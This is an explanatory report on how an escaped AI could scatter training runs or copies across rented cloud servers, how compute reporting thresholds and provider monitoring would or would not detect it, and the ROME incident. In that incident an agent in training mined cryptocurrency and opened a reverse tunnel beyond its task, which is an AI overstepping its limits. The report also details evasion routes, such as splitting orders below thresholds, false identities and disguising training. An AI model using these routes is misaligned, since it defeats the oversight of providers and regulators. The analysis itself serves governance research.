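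Two older networks suggest how large such a project could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network that fast could do 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, nearly six times the example run but only 4 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP, six times Grok 4's. If the largest internet-wide runs kept growing twentyfold a year from their 2025 scale, they would reach 2×10^25 FLOP in a little over a year and 3×10^27 FLOP in about three years.

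The runs since then suggest slower growth. Compute grew about eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) and Covenant-72B (March 2026), or nearly fivefold a year. The frontier has been growing about as fast, so the gap would stay the same. But two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could change it.

An AI would have trouble recruiting as many volunteers as Folding@home did without an appealing cover story. It could pay strangers in cryptocurrency, as Covenant-72B's reward system did. But investigators could also join a network that is open to anyone, and in a DiLoCo run every participant would hold a full copy of the successor's weights.

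### A developer's own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train over the internet from large companies that spread a run over their own data centres. The companies have a much easier problem because they can pay for dedicated fibre between their sites. This lets them use ordinary training, in which the machines exchange updates after every batch, and avoid DiLoCo's loss of efficiency.

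Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a hypothetical training run of 5×10^28 FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The run would use 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would have about 4.8 seconds to process each batch of 1.1 billion tokens. To lengthen the run by at most 5 percent, they would have to exchange gradients for a 72-trillion-parameter model in a quarter of a second. Distance isn't the obstacle, because light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre.

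The exchange needs a link of six million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, including $290 million to install the fibre. The total is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. By comparison, a 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection could exchange gradients in under a second for a model of only 560 million parameters.

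Companies have already tried distributed training on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two sites 1,000 km apart. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That run used Decoupled DiLoCo, a low-communication method, and needed no new fibre, so companies can also use such methods where their links are slow.

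An AI working secretly inside such a company could use the company's links as well as its chips. An AI that rents servers has to use the connections its providers offer, because it can't lay thousands of kilometres of cable. Even for a developer, splitting a frontier run mostly solves the problem of finding enough power in one place. Each site in Epoch AI's example would still draw at least 300 MW, on the scale of Colossus 1.

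### What scattering the example run would cost

The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from extra sites to show roughly how much splitting the example run would cost. It assumes that the same 2,500 GPUs do all the work at $2 per GPU-hour, and it leaves out time spent waiting for exchanges.

| Sites | Servers at each site | Compute needed | Time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1× | 42 days | $5 million |
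| 8 | about 39 | 1.5× | 62 days | $7.5 million |
| 20 | about 16 | 1.8× | 75 days | $9 million |
| 313 | 1 | 3.1× | 128 days | $15 million |

Exchanging weight changes would take additional time. If 313 separate servers did this every 100 steps at one byte per weight, each would send about 80 GB per round. At one gigabit per second, that would take almost 11 minutes after every 53 minutes of computing. The run would then last about five months and cost $18 million. If Google's better results with eight sites also held for 313 servers, the only loss would be the time spent waiting for exchanges, and the run would take 50 days and cost about $6 million.

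In either case, the AI would pay more than for a single cluster, because DiLoCo reduces the communication between chips but not the arithmetic they do. The extra money lets the AI split one order for 313 linked servers into 20 medium-sized orders or 313 small ones, which may also keep each order below legal reporting thresholds.

Splitting the order helps much less for a run the size of Grok 4's. At 11 bytes per parameter, each site would need about 18 linked servers to hold the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, so 145,000 H100s would form about 1,000 sites. If the efficiency loss followed Epoch AI's estimate, the AI would need 3.8 times as much compute, and the rent would rise from about $1 billion to between $3.4 billion and $5.4 billion. On the same 145,000 chips, the run would take more than a year. Even without the loss, the AI would have to open and pay for about 1,000 accounts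 with 144 GPUs each and keep most of them running for 100 days.

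## What rules and cloud providers can see: the 2023 US cluster threshold

An AI that splits a training run into many small compute orders may keep each one below a government's reporting threshold. The best-known such threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order is no longer in force, but its definition of a large computing cluster is precise enough to apply to the cases described so far.

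### A line for models and a line for clusters

The official text in the Federal Register (2023) sets two lines. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to hand over the results of certain safety tests, including any on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set conditions of its own, a cluster counted if

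- its machines were in a single data centre,
- networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines, and
- together they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the third condition amounts to 100,000 H100s. The order doesn't specify a precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough if those operations counted. About 39,000 of the newer GB200 processors, which Colossus 2 uses, have the same 16-bit capacity as 100,000 H100s.

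The definition covers only computing clusters that are large enough, housed together and connected by a network of at least 100 gigabits per second. The links between H100 servers in a training cluster carry 400 gigabits per second for each chip, while an ordinary connection carries one. A company with 100,000 H100s in 50 separate buildings would have had nothing to report under the cluster rule.

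At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of exactly the reportable size needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 29,000 H100s, which is below the reportable size, needs 100 days. A developer could therefore have had to report a model without having a reportable cluster. The cluster rule applied to hardware capacity regardless of use, so the owner of 100,000 linked H100s would have had to report them even if they only ran finished models.

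### Four buyers

The table applies both lines to four buyers of compute, using 16-bit speeds.

| Buyer | Largest linked group | Share of the cluster line | Training compute | Share of the model line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-GPU instance | 2 H100s | 0.002% | none | 0% |
| 1,000 separate two-GPU instances | 2 H100s | 0.002% | none | 0% |
| A DeepSeek-V3-sized run | 2,048 H800s | 2% | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 3% |
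| A Grok 4-sized run over 100 days | 145,000 H100s | 145% | 5×10^26 FLOP | 500% |

Only the Grok 4-sized run comes near either reporting threshold. The thousand instances do not count as one cluster because they are in different places. Even in one building with fast links, their 2,000 GPUs would be only 2 percent of the smallest reportable cluster.

Scattering the Grok 4 run over 1,000 sites would have taken it below the cluster threshold, since each site would have had only 145 GPUs. The model threshold would still have applied, because it is based on total operations, wherever the chips are. But only the organiser of a scattered run knows the total, and an escaped AI would not report it.

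A fixed threshold also catches less as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 takes about 3.7×10^24 in October 2026, almost exactly the size of the example run.

### Rules since 2023

Executive Order 14110 also told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who train very large models. Unless Commerce decided otherwise, a run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition, so a scattered run would not have qualified, however much compute it used.

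In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a proposal to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and require foreign resellers to do the same. A company would also have to report to Commerce when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Neither duty would cover an AI that rented its chips through an American front company. The proposal created no immediate obligations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*.

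President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks stem from a separate order from January 2021. It is unclear what has happened to either part of the proposal since the rescission. A newer order, from June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its oversight as voluntary and notes that it does not include licensing.

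Two laws with compute thresholds remain. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places additional duties on the model's developer. California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue threshold to determine which developers must publish information about their safety practices.

| Rule | Line | Who has to act | Status |
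|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP for a model, 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster | developers and owners of clusters | rescinded in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal | for Commerce to set | US cloud companies, about foreign customers | proposed in January 2024, later status unclear |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | developers that put a model on the EU market | duties for such models began in August 2025 |
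| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue | large developers | took effect in January 2026 |

DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute at the EU threshold, so a run of its size would stay below all the thresholds. The Grok 4 run used 50 times the compute at the EU threshold, but the EU duties begin when a developer puts the model on the market, and an AI that trained a successor for its own use would not put it on the market. Neither law requires cloud companies to report what their customers train.

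No rule in the table counts the compute a model uses after training. The EU comes closest. Its code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference into account, according to Ord, and inference used by a developer to produce training data counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### What a provider can see

A cloud company knows much more about its customers than any of these rules would have required it to report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what large and small providers collect, based on interviews and the providers' privacy policies.

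| Information | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | name, billing address, payment card, IP address | much of it |
| Billing records | hardware ordered, hours of use | hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | power use, traffic between servers | only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server measurements, at some providers | how busy the chips and their memory are | only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
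| Code and data | the program, the training data | providers normally do not collect this |

An AI can therefore lie about who it is far more easily than about what it rents. Companies commenting on an early version of the Commerce proposal said providers have no standard set of identity data, though they normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security says attackers who use US cloud servers can quickly move to replacement servers afterwards, sometimes through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. Copies of an AI on small rentals could move the same way.

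A cloud provider could learn most of what matters about a large training run in one place from billing records alone. For a scattered run, network traffic is more informative. In the example run on 313 separate servers, each server would send about 80 GB of updates roughly once an hour. A server running a hundred copies of the model, each writing 100 tokens per second, would send less than 0.4 GB of text in an hour. Regular 80 GB bursts would not prove training, since backups can look similar, and the compression used in some internet-wide runs would make the bursts much smaller.

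Cloud providers can easily close an account, but Heim and colleagues note that providers can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that found a copy of an escaped AI running on one account could close that account but still not know which other customers were running the same weights.

### Telling training from inference

Cloud providers have a harder time telling from an order whether a few linked servers are training a model or running one. A customer with 16 linked H100 servers could be serving a very large model or doing the weight updates for a reinforcement learning run like INTELLECT-3's. Researchers have tested whether physical measurements can distinguish the two uses without access to the customer's data.

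Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They recorded these readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. The runs included language models, image generation, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from the other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. It was less reliable against some disguised training that it had not seen before, and it needs readings that nobody has tampered with.

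The classifier also labelled about 3 percent of the non-training samples as training. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 servers that do no training would have about 300 false alarms at any moment. Each sample covers only 30 seconds, so the provider could wait for repeated alarms before acting, but a server whose workload resembles training once may well trigger another false alarm.

Power use can help distinguish training from inference. Training uses about three times as much energy per token because it includes a backward pass, and its power use drops briefly during each weight update, when the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory.

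Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used electrical measurements from outside a chip to identify what kind of work it was doing. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second in five-second recordings. The 930 recordings covered 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

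A customer can't falsify such a measurement through software, but someone must install and protect the probe. The researchers also tried four ways of making training look like inference. Their improved detector caught at least 98 percent of the disguised runs, but only after they added a rule for the disguise that had been hardest to catch. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. An AI that used them would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours, which would raise the cost of DeepSeek-V3's official training from $5.6 million to between $8 million and $18 million.

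Neither experiment involved hundreds of linked servers. Large runs may be easier to recognise, since Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training more reliably on several GPUs than on one, because the GPUs also exchange data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests checking how many chips are in use, whether they run steadily near their peak, and whether their communication matches the patterns of parallel training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers high numerical precision too unreliable as a sign of training, because developers also train at low precision, as DeepSeek did with V3.

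Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference. In the INTELLECT-3 run, 44 of the 60 servers only generated attempts at tasks, which is inference. If an AI rented those servers from other companies, each provider would correctly classify the work as inference and would see no sign that a training run depended on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for rules as inference accounts for more of the computation and the two kinds of computation become more alike.

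Even if a provider correctly classifies a 16-server order as training, that alone is no reason to intervene, because many legitimate customers train models. If someone splits a run among several providers, each can recognise its share as training without knowing that the shares belong together. To connect them, the providers or a regulator would have to combine their records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises assuming that seemingly unrelated customers may be working for a single actor.

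Even a perfect classifier of training and inference workloads would be of little use for finding copies of an escaped AI, because it would label them "inference", the same as a shop's chatbot.

### Whether rules should count inference

The main argument for extending the rules is that extra inference can make a model perform like one trained with more compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, far below every general threshold, that matches a model trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference. However, gains often level off before that point.

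Ord thinks the most capable models will probably still take large amounts of training compute and can benefit from more inference too, so he does not conclude that governments should drop training thresholds. He discusses adding a second, lower threshold, for instance at 10^24 FLOP, for models whose developers have prepared them for long reasoning. This would cover more of the relevant models but make the rules less clear. He also discusses testing what a model can do with a large inference budget and basing the developer's legal duties on the result. The EU AI Act lets officials classify a model by its capabilities in this way, but California's law does not.

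Both changes concern developers and their models. They would do little about an AI that had already taken its weights and was renting servers, because the legal duties would fall on the original developer. A rule would have to cover the use of compute itself to reveal the copies, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no comprehensive framework for that yet.

Applying the 10^26 FLOP threshold to inference would not work. On Epoch AI's figures for October 2025, the chips that OpenAI used to run its models could do about 10^25 FLOP a day, so OpenAI would have crossed the threshold in ten days. A two-GPU instance would take about 4,000 years, even at the utilisation assumed for training. A threshold low enough to catch that instance would also catch nearly everyone who rents a GPU server. To find a thousand copies spread over dozens of companies, somebody would have to collect data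 on small customers from all those companies and work out which accounts belong together.

In comments on the early version of the Commerce Department's proposal, most companies expected identity checks to impose substantial costs, and some doubted that the checks would stop skilled attackers. Others wanted any collection of customer data to comply with European and Californian privacy law. Some warned that the threat of restrictions on foreign customers would drive those customers to providers outside the United States. Commerce responded with exemptions for providers that follow good security practices and with standards that depend on a provider's size and risk.

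Heim and colleagues try to limit these drawbacks by restricting oversight to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This protects most customers' privacy, but it also leaves out a $5.6 million training run and every small population of copies. Physical measurements reduce the privacy problem because they don't show what a customer is computing. But they also don't show who the customer is, which is the important question for copies.

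### The firewall alerts that exposed ROME

In one real case, a security system exposed an AI agent's misuse of GPUs without any compute threshold. A team had trained the agent, ROME, on Alibaba Cloud servers. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes reinforcement learning in which ROME used tools and ran code in what was meant to be a closed environment.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was using tools and running code. The team also found in its logs that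 ROME had started the activity itself.

ROME diverted some of the GPUs provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency and opened a reverse tunnel to an outside address. A firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't stop such a tunnel, because the connection starts from the inside. Neither action was part of ROME's tasks or needed to complete them. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning and does not report how many GPUs the mining used or how long it lasted.

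The team had ordered the GPUs for training and expected them to be busy, so GPU use could not have exposed the agent. The network traffic was unusual, but the firewall showed only that something was wrong, and the team needed its own logs of the agent's actions to find the cause. A cloud company would not normally have such logs for an outside customer. An AI that rented a server in its own name or a false one would control the logs itself, and it could run copies there without probing the provider's network. It would risk similar alerts if it used the server to make money by breaking into other people's systems.
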